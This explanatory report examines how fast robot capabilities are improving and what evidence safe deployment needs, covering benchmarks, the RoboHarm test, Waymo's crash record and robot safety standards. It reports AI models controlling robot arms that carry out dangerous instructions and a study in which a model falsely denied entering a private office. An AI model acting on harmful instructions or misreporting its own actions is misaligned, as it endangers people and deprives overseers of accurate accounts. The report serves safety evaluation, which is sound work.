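For robot arms, METR used 18 tasks from RLBench, the older simulated suite, and took the length of each demonstration as the time a person would need. METR still needed task-by-task RLBench results, among other data, to check whether longer tasks are harder for models. Length was a poor guide to difficulty in some other domains, such as questions about videos. It may be a poor guide for robots too, because threading a needle takes a person seconds but may be harder for a robot than carrying boxes across a warehouse, which can take a person an hour.

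METR also warned that benchmarks may exaggerate progress. Benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, and therefore easy to train on, and researchers may tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect rapid gains.

### Leaderboards and household challenges

Other evidence from before the autumn of 2026 pointed to moderate progress. Roboticist Chris Paxton's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* compared RoboLab, RoboArena and MolmoSpaces, a simulated benchmark that includes mobile robots. New models kept taking first place, but no model dominated all three lists. π0.5 stayed near the top much longer than older language models usually do on their leaderboards. Some hybrid systems that combined AI models with conventional motion planning also did well on MolmoSpaces.

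This fits the slow year in the index, when the leader's odds rose only 2.4-fold. It also shows why changes of leader are a poor measure of speed, because five companies can take turns in first place by improving one percentage point each, and one company can make large gains without the leader changing.

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household tasks, such as opening doors and making a peanut butter sandwich, and expected them to take robots years. Within months, a robot from Physical Intelligence had done most of them. Scientific American counts 11 and Understanding AI (2026) counts 10.

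Holson's list measured the time to a first success, which can be much shorter than the time to reliable performance. Physical Intelligence trained its robot separately for the tasks, and the robot succeeded about half the time. Training it to turn a sock inside out took 176 demonstrations, or about eight hours of data.

In January 2026 Holson released a harder list of tasks, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg. By early September, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them. Progress looks very fast on the first list and slow on the second, partly because Holson chose how hard to make each list.

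### The 100 metres

The sprint at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing has none of these scoring problems, because the distance is fixed and the result is a measured time. In 2025 the fastest robot took more than 20 seconds. Understanding AI reports a winning time of 8.86 seconds in August 2026, while Hindustan Times' *What the robots are telling us* (2026) gives 8.64 seconds for a robot called Tiangong Ultra. Either time beats Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds and means the best robot's speed more than doubled in a year.

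This is strong evidence of better motors, balance and running control, but weak evidence of progress in useful work. Brian Machado, who runs the robot maker Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is comparatively simple because "the floor doesn't do anything." The same is true of running on a track, whereas a shirt changes shape when a robot grips it and a glass may slip.

Extrapolating the sprint times also quickly produces absurd results. If the time kept falling by the same factor each year, a robot would run 100 metres in about 4 seconds in 2027 and under 2 seconds in 2028, at an average speed of more than 200 km/h. Growth in a success rate must also slow down, because the rate cannot exceed 100%, but a forecaster can't work out from that limit when the slowdown will begin.

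### Which rates the evidence supports

Understanding Robots argues that perhaps nobody knows how fast robot capabilities are advancing. Robot companies work on different tasks with different robot bodies, and success at one task is often a poor guide to success at another. Language model developers, by contrast, mostly pursue the same skills, coding and acting as agents on a computer, so their results on different benchmarks tend to rise together and a single number can summarise them reasonably well.

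The argument appeared before Playground's November analysis, and the index now provides the kind of overall number that robotics had lacked. But if robot skills don't improve together, the rating still depends on which benchmarks people happen to build and which policies enter them. The index could also miss progress at the leading American robot companies, which mostly stay out of public tests.

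Forecasts from people in the industry vary widely. In August 2026 Wang Xingxing, the head of the humanoid maker Unitree, thought a breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT could take a decade. After GPT-6 Astra's release he thought it could come within one or two years, according to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* (2026). He defines the breakthrough as robots completing 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, Alex Gajewski of Pantograph expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. Understanding Robots' *Let's learn about robots together* says driverless cars took 15 years to get from promising demonstrations to medium-scale use, and that a similar delay is possible for robots.

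Visitors to a robotics conference may also see little sign of the gains in the index. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin in November 2026, acknowledges that benchmark scores had improved over the year but says the advances were hard for non-experts to notice. Large gains can be hard to see when robots still fail most of the time. If a policy's success rate on a difficult task rises from 2% to 20%, its odds of success rise 12-fold, but someone watching a few attempts will probably still see it fail.

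The best-supported estimate for manipulation is that the odds doubled every four to six months over the two years to late 2026. The index and RoboLab both show roughly this pace, although the index measures the odds of outscoring a rival and RoboLab measures the odds of success. The estimate applies to the best systems on short benchmark tasks and includes a much slower year in the middle of the period.

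The evidence also suggests that language models really did get much better at controlling robots in the autumn of 2026. All three model families improved substantially on the humanoid test with the same control software. But two releases in eight days are too few to establish a new long-term rate, so the five-week doubling is best read as describing only that autumn.

The trend in hardware prices is clearer. The average cost of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, according to Hindustan Times, halving about every 13 months. Part of the fall could come from Unitree selling more small models, and a cheaper robot isn't necessarily more capable.

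No comparable trend exists yet for reliable work in homes. Figure's robots finished 56% of their trials in 30 unfamiliar homes in 2026, but one result doesn't show how fast they are improving. To measure that, Figure or an independent evaluator would have to repeat the same chores under the same rules, in homes new to the robots, and record how often a person has to help.

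## RoboHarm: what greater skill means when an instruction is dangerous

A robot that finishes more of the tasks it attempts will also finish more of the dangerous ones, unless it refuses more often. The Robot Intelligence Index can't show whether this is happening, because it only compares how well policies do ordinary tasks.

If someone asks a robot to put a can on a lit stove, an open can of soup would be fine, but a spray can could burst. A safety test might measure *recognition* (whether the policy identifies the spray can and the danger), *refusal* (whether it declines to go ahead), or *ability* (whether the robot could have put the can on the stove if it had tried). One trial rarely reveals all three. If the can lands on the floor, the robot may have dropped it by accident. If the can reaches the stove, the policy may have missed the danger, or identified it and carried on.

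### Five dangerous requests

Robocurve's RoboHarm, published on 18 September 2026, measures refusals and completed actions on real hardware. Three models took turns controlling the same pair of robot arms: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2, a VLA from the Allen Institute for AI. The two language models controlled the arms through a harness.

The evaluators asked each model to stab a baby doll, heat a pressurised can, push a metal tool into a toaster, put a battery pack in water, and mix two cleaning chemicals that together give off a toxic gas. Some of the dangerous items were only props. Each model received each request 20 times, for 300 trials in total. The requests were worded plainly, whereas researchers in RoboPAIR, a 2024 experiment, had needed specially written prompts to get past the models' safety training.

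According to ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku*, every scene also contained a harmless object, such as bread, a kettle or vegetables. People then watched the video and read the transcript of each trial, and put it in one of five categories, from a refusal on safety grounds to a completed harmful act.

The table shows Robocurve's results as given in Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*.

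| Model | Safety refusals | Attempts | Completed | Completed per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97 | 60 | 61.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 80 | 34 | 42.5% |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 71 | 6 | 8.5% |

The 97% in the headline is Astra's figure alone. The three models together attempted 248 of the 300 requests, or 83%.

Fable refused all 20 requests in the doll task and attempted all 80 others. Astra's two safety refusals concerned the can and the battery pack.

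News reports disagree about these numbers. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports that Astra never refused on safety grounds, while ČT24 reports that it refused the doll task once. The disagreement probably comes from one doll trial that Astra did not attempt but that the evaluators did not count as a safety refusal. Leong also reports that MolmoAct2 attempted every request, which does not fit its 71 attempts.

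As a VLA, MolmoAct2 cannot refuse in words. In 29 trials it neither refused nor made a recognisable attempt. This is weak evidence of caution, because eight days earlier the same model had completed none of its 100 trials on StationeryBench, another Robocurve test. Robocurve concludes in its report that the low completion rate "reflects capability, not safety".

### Attempts multiplied by skill

The share of dangerous requests that end in a completed act is the product of two rates:

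harmful completions = attempt rate × completion rate per attempt

The product is 60% for Astra (0.97 × 0.619), 34% for Fable (0.80 × 0.425) and 6% for MolmoAct2 (0.71 × 0.085). A low product can come from frequent refusals or from clumsiness, but clumsiness gives less protection as robots improve.

The next table shows what would happen if the models became more skilful but refused no more often than they do now. It assumes that the odds of completing an attempt double every five months for a year. This rate is in the middle of the range that the Robot Intelligence Index and RoboLab suggest for the best systems on ordinary tasks.

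| Model | Attempt rate | Completion per attempt, now | After a year | Harmful completions, now | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 62% | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 80% | 43% | 80% | 34% | 64% |
| MolmoAct2 | 71% | 8% | 33% | 6% | 23% |

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody has measured how fast skill at these five tasks is rising. It also probably understates MolmoAct2's harmful completions. If the 29 trials without an attempt were failures to get started, a better version of the model would attempt more of the requests. If it attempted all of them, its harmful completion rate would reach 33%.

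Refusals would have to rise quickly to cancel the effect of better skill. If Fable's completion rate per attempt doubled to 85%, its refusal rate would have to triple, from 20% to 60%, to keep harmful completions at 34% of requests.

A failed attempt can still hurt someone, for example if the robot drops a spray can beside the flame or spills one of the chemicals on the floor. The completion rate therefore understates the danger from a clumsy robot.

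Greater skill also leaves less time for a person to step in. Astra took a median of 107 seconds in the doll trials it attempted, with 15 calls to the model, so somebody standing nearby could have pressed a stop button. Specialised policies can finish a simple movement in seconds, and language models will probably get faster.

Fable's refusals came after a single model call and a median of 23 seconds, so they did not depend on anyone stopping the arm. But *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that refusals are a weak safeguard and that the machine itself needs limits. The results support this, because a household that relied on Fable's refusals would have had no protection in four of the five scenes.

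### Why Fable refused only one task

Only the doll request named a violent act. The others used ordinary verbs such as "put" and "pour", and were dangerous because of the objects involved. A model could therefore have refused the doll request because of a single word, without understanding anything about the scene.

GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* explains why this matters more for robots than for chatbots. A chatbot can treat a request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous in almost any conversation. But a robot told to pour hot water can't tell from the words alone whether the request is dangerous, because it's a normal request if the water goes into a mug and a dangerous one if somebody's hand is in the way.

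However, the doll was also the only human-like target, so Fable may have refused because of what it saw. One published transcript reads, "I'm not willing to have a real robot perform a stabbing motion." The quote mentions the motion but not the doll, which slightly favours the first explanation. However, a model's stated reason is not always what produced its answer.

RoboHarm used one wording for each scene, so its results can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the human-like target. Two more scenes would help. In one, the evaluators would ask for the same violent motion, in the same words, against a cushion. In the other, they would keep the doll but describe the movement in neutral words. If Fable refused only the cushion request, the likely cause would be the wording, and if it refused only the doll request, the likely cause would be the human-like target.

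One could also reasonably object to counting the doll task as harmful, because stabbing a doll injures nobody. A model that identifies the doll as a toy and goes ahead may have interpreted the scene correctly. Heating a real pressurised can would be dangerous however the model interpreted it.

The choice matters because the doll task accounts for most of the difference between Astra and Fable. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* reports that Astra completed 17 of its doll trials, while Fable completed none. On the other four tasks, Astra completed 43 of 78 attempts (55%) and Fable 34 of 80 (43%), a gap that could be due to chance. Fable completed the pressurised can task more often than Astra, in 16 of 20 attempts compared with 12 of 19. RoboHarm therefore gives little reason to consider one model safer than the other on the hazards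 a household is likely to encounter.

### Three hundred trials, five scenes

Repeating each request 20 times shows how consistently a model responds to that request, but gives much less evidence about how it responds to dangerous requests in general. Fable refused in one scene out of five. Even if those five were a random sample of the dangerous things people might ask a robot to do, the true share that Fable refuses could be anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. The sample was not random, because Robocurve chose the scenes.

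The overall refusal rate depends on the choice of scenes, just as RoboDojo's ranking depends on its mix of tasks. If half of the scenes had involved violence against a human-like figure, and Fable had behaved as it did here, its refusal rate would have been 50% instead of 20%.

ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reports a much lower rate in a later Robocurve experiment, where five models attempted 81 of 300 dangerous requests (27%) when they saw ordinary video. The models and tasks partly differed from those in RoboHarm, so the lower rate doesn't show that models became more cautious between September and November.

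Hardware trouble affected the results less. An overheated arm ended 25 of the 300 trials, and the evaluators counted 22 of these as failed attempts. Leaving out all 25 trials doesn't change the ranking, though it raises Astra's completion rate per attempt from 61.9% to 64.5%, Fable's from 42.5% to 44.4% and MolmoAct2's from 8.5% to 10.2%.

RoboHarm also has no separate set of harmless requests, so a robot that refused everything would have a perfect record despite being useless. Asking each model to make similar movements with safe objects would reveal such excessive caution. It would also show whether Fable could have made the stabbing motion it refused.

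The models were following instructions, and nothing in the test suggests that they wanted to cause harm or would have acted this way unprompted. Origo's *Nyugtalanító kísérlet* (2026) adds that the results do not show how today's household or industrial robots would behave. A commercial robot may have other safeguards, such as a separate program that blocks certain movements.

Robocurve sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from public concern about untested robots. But it published the logs and video of all 300 trials along with its scoring rules, which lets outsiders check whether a trial scored as an "attempt" really was one.

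### Safe answers and unsafe actions

None of the three developers appears to have replied publicly to RoboHarm. Leong reports that Jay Chooi, Robocurve's co-founder, has observed that these models consistently refuse harmful requests in a chat window but not when they control a robot arm. Chooi's explanation to CNET, according to Origo, was that the physical and visual setting is very different from the one developers optimised the models for.

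Research at Anthropic supports the idea that safe behaviour in text may not carry over to controlling a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely and honestly when the researchers described the situations in words, but did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations.

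The researchers found that the models often misunderstood their surroundings. Better refusal training alone would not fix this, because a model can't refuse to hand a toddler a knife if it hasn't recognized that the person is a toddler. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the 30% figure is not an estimate of how often such failures would happen in a home.

The study also found that a robot's own account of what it did can be false. In 62 of 100 simulations, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. A safety test therefore needs a camera or the simulator's records as well as the model's report.

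### Testing recognition without a robot

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks, first released in 2025, mainly test whether a model can recognize unsafe or unacceptable actions in situations presented as text, pictures or video. Some situations come from hospital records of injuries, so they include accidents that a test designer might not think of. Because most questions require no robot, evaluators can cover far more hazards than the five in RoboHarm.

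A model that gives the right answer may still act unsafely. Let recognition be the share of hazards that the model identifies, and follow-through the share of identified hazards for which it then refuses:

refusal rate = recognition × follow-through

A model that recognizes 90% of dangerous requests but refuses only 20% of those it recognizes will refuse 18% of dangerous requests overall. Perfect recognition would raise that to only 20%, while refusing 90% of the requests it recognizes would raise it to 81%. A test like ASIMOV measures recognition, while RoboHarm measures only the overall refusal rate. If Astra did well on questions about heated cans but still put one on the stove, developers would know to work on getting it to act on the dangers it recognizes.

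Even the recognition score may overstate how well a real robot would recognise danger. A written description gives the model the relevant facts, such as that the can is pressurised. On a real table, the label may face away from the camera, and the model also has to plan the next movement.

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence and Unlawful Actions* (2025) also tested models using text. According to PsyPost's *LLM powered robots are prone to discriminatory and dangerous behavior*, the researchers listed commands that ranged from making coffee to theft, surveillance and physical harm. The models rated how acceptable and how feasible each command was. Lindahl (2025) reports that the researchers based the harmful commands partly on FBI reports about the use of technology for abuse. Every model failed by approving at least one command that could cause serious harm.

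Separating the two ratings can help identify a model that rejects a command only because it rates the command as impossible. Such a model could become more dangerous when it controls a better robot. But a feasibility rating is only the model's estimate, and MolmoAct2 shows how much accepting a task can differ from being able to do it.

### The fragile dish

Many accidents with robots will involve a reasonable request. Artificial Analysis tested such a request in its simulated humanoid benchmark by replacing the ordinary dish in the dishwasher task with a breakable one. Laurente-Ticong reports that the instructions said the dish was fragile. Seven of the nine models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, still broke it at least once.

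The instructions warned the models about the hazard, and loading a dishwasher gives no reason to refuse, so the experiment mainly tests careful handling. The warning was not enough to ensure safe handling, but the experiment doesn't show why. A model may have failed to act on the warning, or it may have attempted a gentler grip but lacked the control to hold the dish safely. Measuring grip force with and without the warning would help distinguish these explanations.

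Knowing that a model broke the dish "at least once" also makes it hard to estimate the risk per attempt, because the chance of at least one breakage rises with the number of attempts. A model that breaks the dish in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of breaking it at least once in ten attempts and a 99.5% chance in fifty. The two models that never broke the dish were not necessarily careful, since the models rarely got even an ordinary dish into the rack and a robot is unlikely to drop a dish it never lifts.

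Better grasping should reduce accidental harm, but in RoboHarm it makes harm more likely because the instructions are dangerous. A company could truthfully report that its new robot breaks fewer dishes even though it has also become much better at carrying out dangerous instructions.

A better robot may break a smaller share of the dishes it handles but more dishes in total, because people give it more work. A robot that breaks 5% of the dishes it handles, and handles ten a week, breaks one every two weeks. If a better model breaks 1% but handles 200 a week, it breaks two every week.

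## Driverless taxis and robot safety rules: how much evidence a deployment needs

A robot that does 50 household tasks a day has about 18,000 chances a year to break something or hurt someone. Benchmarks usually include only 10 to 50 trials of each task. They also rarely separate harmless failures from dangerous ones, so a robot that leaves a knife in the drawer can get the same score as one that drops it on someone's foot.

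### The rule of three

Even a test without a single dangerous failure can't show that a robot never fails, because a robot with a low failure rate will often pass by luck. If the true rate is *p* per trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

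p ≈ 3 / n

This is the *rule of three*. To show that a robot is 99.9% reliable, an evaluator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. At Pantograph's pace, six robots would take four weeks to run them. If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the evaluator needs about 4,700 trials in total.

RoboHarm ran 20 trials for each request. A robot that passes all 20 could still have a failure rate as high as about 14%, the one-sided 95% confidence bound. At 50 tasks a day, that would mean seven failures daily.

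*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists apply the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. These questions also apply to robots. An evaluator who checks only whether the block is in the bowl won't notice if the arm hit someone's hand on the way.

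Three thousand clean trials at an empty table are also almost no evidence about what happens when a toddler reaches for the block.

### RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

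That is a minimum, because even very safe cars will have some fatal crashes. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet, and it would take even longer if they were safer.

The required distance depends on the confidence level and the type of harm. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which replaces the 3 in the calculation with 0.7 and cuts the requirement to 64 million miles. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars match human drivers on injuries.

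Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish, before release, how often driverless cars kill people. They recommended rules that change as evidence arrives. This approach exposes other people on the road to a risk nobody has measured, but starting with a small fleet reduces that risk. If the fleet caused deaths and injuries at ten times the human rate, it would cause on average about 0.1 deaths and eight injuries in its first million miles. Human drivers would cause fewer than one injury over the same distance. The injuries would probably reveal the problem before anyone died.

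### Waymo's record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, expands in stages. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) explains that in a new city, human drivers first drive the cars to map the streets, then tests with specialists follow, and paid rides may come later. California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. Waymo (2026) says its system goes through a formal safety review, with published acceptance criteria, before it drives on public roads.

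Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Waymo also restricts its own service when it finds a problem. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. It did so even though, according to the Arizona news report *Data*, federal records showed no Waymo incidents at freeway construction sites in Phoenix.

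By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar trips, a reduction of 82%. Waymo published these figures for each area in its previous update, which ran to March:

| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
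|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.57 | 2.03 | −72% |
| San Francisco | 0.70 | 7.25 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.91 | 2.42 | −62% |
| Austin | 0.70 | 3.35 | −79% |
| Atlanta | 0.93 | 6.60 | −86% |

Waymo's own rates vary much less than the benchmarks do, so the percentages depend heavily on how well Waymo estimates the human rate. To estimate it, Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and then makes two adjustments.

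The first adjustment accounts for crashes not reported to the police, an estimated 32% of injury crashes according to a federal study. If only 68% of crashes are recorded, the true rate is the recorded rate divided by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%.

The second allows for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles in a quiet district and six in a busy one, and drive three-quarters of their miles in the quiet one. Their average is three. If Waymo splits its miles equally between the districts, the fair benchmark is four.

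Chance has only a small effect on the overall result. Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, which gives a 95% interval for the reduction of roughly 80% to 85%. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) notes that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles Americans drive each year, but Waymo correctly replies that precision depends mainly on the number of crashes in the smaller group. The result for serious injuries and deaths is less precise. Waymo reports about 3 such crashes against the 58 expected from the benchmark, a 95% reduction with an interval of about 85% to 99%.

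Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, the distance RAND's test requires, but the test assumes no deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after another car hit them. If researchers count deaths regardless of fault, and this was the only one, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, which Waymo would reach in 2027 at 50 million miles a quarter. RAND's death rate covers freeways and country roads as well as city streets, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

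### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made its own comparison using 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes serious enough for a police report and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's, but both studies use crash reports that Waymo files with the government, so the check is not completely independent.

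Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* bases the 68% reduction on rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate rests on 64 crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), so the true reduction could be from about 60% to 76%. Results for single cities are even less certain. IIHS found a 35% reduction in San Francisco and a 4% increase in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

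The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the IIHS study. The study leaves out freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes. Waymo's cars also often drive empty, so fewer people can be injured in a collision. But empty seats can't explain all of the improvement, because Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

Other critics told Infobae that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. The result may then mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a good objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a new car, but a weaker one to the claim that streets become safer when Waymo replaces today's average driving. Waymo says it set out to test the second claim.

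Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that overall statistics can draw attention away from unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months. At Waymo's recent mileage, that is about eight per million miles, twelve times the rate of injury crashes. The federal reporting order counts any physical contact, and Waymo reports that 41% of its crashes up to March changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. A comparison of two fleets is therefore valid only if it includes the same kinds of crash for both.

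IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. Its researchers also had to read crash descriptions by hand, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow. They want a national system that collects crash and mileage data in a standard form.

### What carries over to other robots

The easiest part to copy from driverless taxis would be a reporting system, in which robot makers report every injury and the number of hours their robots worked. But the danger varies more between hours of robot work than between miles of city driving. A robot carrying hot soup past children for an hour puts people at much more risk than one folding towels in an empty room. The reports would therefore also have to include the task and how long people were within the robot's reach.

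A human baseline is harder to establish for household robots than for driverless taxis. Police record crashes and states estimate how far people drive, so researchers can calculate a human crash rate. Hospitals record injuries from kitchen knives, but nobody counts how often people carry a knife across a kitchen. Without that number, researchers can't calculate a human injury rate to compare with a robot's.

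Factories are in a better position because employers can record both injuries and hours worked. If people doing a certain job have three injuries per 200,000 hours, then by the rule of three, robots would have to do the job for about 200,000 hours without injuring anyone to show that they are no more dangerous. BMW's pilot with Figure's humanoid lasted about 1,250 hours, or 1/160 of that time. Even if the robot hurt nobody, the pilot could rule out only a rate above one injury per 420 hours, or about one every 52 eight-hour shifts.

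Waymo's task is also narrow. Its cars carry passengers on roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so nearly every mile is evidence about the same service. A household robot's record with towels is very weak evidence about how it handles knives. To show that a robot is 99.9% reliable on each of 100 different tasks, evaluators need about 300,000 trials without a failure. Pooling all the tasks would take fewer trials, but a good average could hide one task that the robot performs dangerously.

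### What present rules check

The table shows four sets of rules that apply, or will apply, to robots near people.

| Rules | Status in late 2026 | Scope | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Revised in 2025 | Industrial robots and the workspaces built around them | Hazards |
| ISO 25785-1 | Draft | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Hazards |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Machines sold in the EU, including robots | Hazards and how the maker assesses them |
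| EU AI Act, duties for AI in products | Postponed to August 2028 | AI with a safety role in certain regulated products | The developer's process |

None of these safety rules sets a minimum success rate on ordinary tasks. ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization, requires companies to identify hazards and reduce them, for example with fences, speed limits or sensors that stop the arm. The website Humanoid Liability reports that the standard's 2025 revision incorporated an earlier document with limits on the force and pressure of contact between robots and people.

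A simple model shows how a force limit works. Treat the body part as a spring with stiffness *k*, and let μ be the effective moving mass of robot and body part together. In a collision at speed *v*, the energy of movement, ½μv², goes into compressing the spring, which stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the peak force:

F = v × √(μ × k)

If μ is 8 kg and *k* is 25,000 newtons per metre, the force is 112 newtons at 0.25 metres per second and 447 newtons at 1 metre per second. If the limit for that body part were 150 newtons, the engineer would have to slow the arm to about a third of a metre per second.

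This formula does not include the robot's skill, so a skilful robot can exceed a limit that a clumsy one meets. Skill still affects the hazard, because a robot that has learned to pick up a knife can apply the same force to a much smaller area of skin.

Cutting the power stops a fixed arm safely in many cases, but a balancing robot such as a humanoid may fall on someone. ISO's proposal for a new standard explained that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of robots moving around. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta, a supplier involved in the work, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to completion in 2028, while Humanoid Liability estimates 2027. The German standards body DIN lists a planned European version.

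ISO limits the draft to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't settle whether a humanoid is safe at home. For household robots, ISO refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls.

The EU Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks, reduce them and document the result. An outside body must check certain safety functions that rely on machine learning. This could include a learned system that detects people and stops a robot arm, but using a learned policy to fold towels would not by itself require an outside check.

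The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems cover risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Developers must state how accurate their system is, but the Act sets no common minimum accuracy for robot tasks. Whether a robot falls under these duties depends on what its AI does and which product law covers the machine.

### When an update changes the robot

Under ISO 10218, a company assesses a particular use of a robot, so a new tool or task calls for a new assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, makers must consider foreseeable changes in advance. Anyone who later makes a change the maker did not plan takes on the maker's duties if the change creates a hazard that requires new protection. The AI Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, except for changes the developer planned and assessed at the start.

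These rules work best when an update has a clear purpose, such as adding a faster walking mode. But a new language model may improve performance on hundreds of tasks at once, including some that nobody thought to assess. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was released only eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra and was much better at controlling a simulated humanoid. If a robot uses such a model over the internet, a model update can change the robot's abilities even if nobody modifies the robot itself.

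Evidence from an old version may not apply to a new one. With six robots, running 3,000 new trials of each of three tasks would take twelve weeks, longer than the gap between those two models. Waymo's 271.3 million miles also combine years of different software, so a worse new version would change the average only slowly.

Developers could reduce the retesting by keeping limits on speed, force and distance from people in a separate controller that updates to the main model can't change. Evaluators could then concentrate on hazards the controller doesn't prevent, such as a robot gaining the ability to open a bottle of bleach.

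### Arm's six levels

In September 2026 the chip designer Arm proposed a scale for describing robots. Henry's *Arm brings the ecosystem together to build and define the next phase* calls the scale a starting point and compares it to the SAE levels for cars, which describe how much of the driving a vehicle does itself. *Roboty dostały skalę od 0 do 5*, from Spider's Web, explains the levels as follows.

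| Level | Name | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|
| RL0 | Reactive | Follow preset rules |
| RL1 | Deliberative | Plan within a defined task |
| RL2 | Adaptive | Change its actions after a problem, such as a failed grasp |
| RL3 | Contextual | Consider the purpose of the task, and so pick up a box it has dropped |
| RL4 | Cognitive | Break a broad goal into tasks and coordinate them |
| RL5 | Self-improving | Use experience to improve its methods over time |

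A separate profile covers abilities such as movement, manipulation and interaction with people. A humanoid that can plan a melody but can't pick up a shirt could therefore have a high level but a poor manipulation profile.

A robot's level describes its kind of behaviour, but not how often it fails. Arm's *Robotics Capability Framework* states that the scale does not standardise performance, so one RL3 robot could fail once in a hundred tasks and another once in two. The level also leaves out the robot's physical form, although a falling humanoid can injure someone in ways that a small fixed arm with the same software cannot. A rival proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026), rates autonomy and physical form separately.

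Arm has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Jon Peddie Research, Arm estimates that computing for robots and other physical machines could be worth $200 billion a year in the 2030s.

The scale could still help a regulator choose tests. An RL2 robot tries again after a failed grasp, so evaluators should check what it does if someone reaches in before the next attempt. An RL5 robot changes its methods during use, so its test results become outdated even if the maker doesn't update it.

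A higher level would justify more testing, but not looser oversight. To loosen oversight, a company would need results for the same robot, software and job, with people nearby as often as in real use. If a warehouse accepted at most one dangerous failure per 10,000 shelf-stocking tasks, the robot would need to complete about 30,000 tasks without one to show it met that limit.

### Remote supervision

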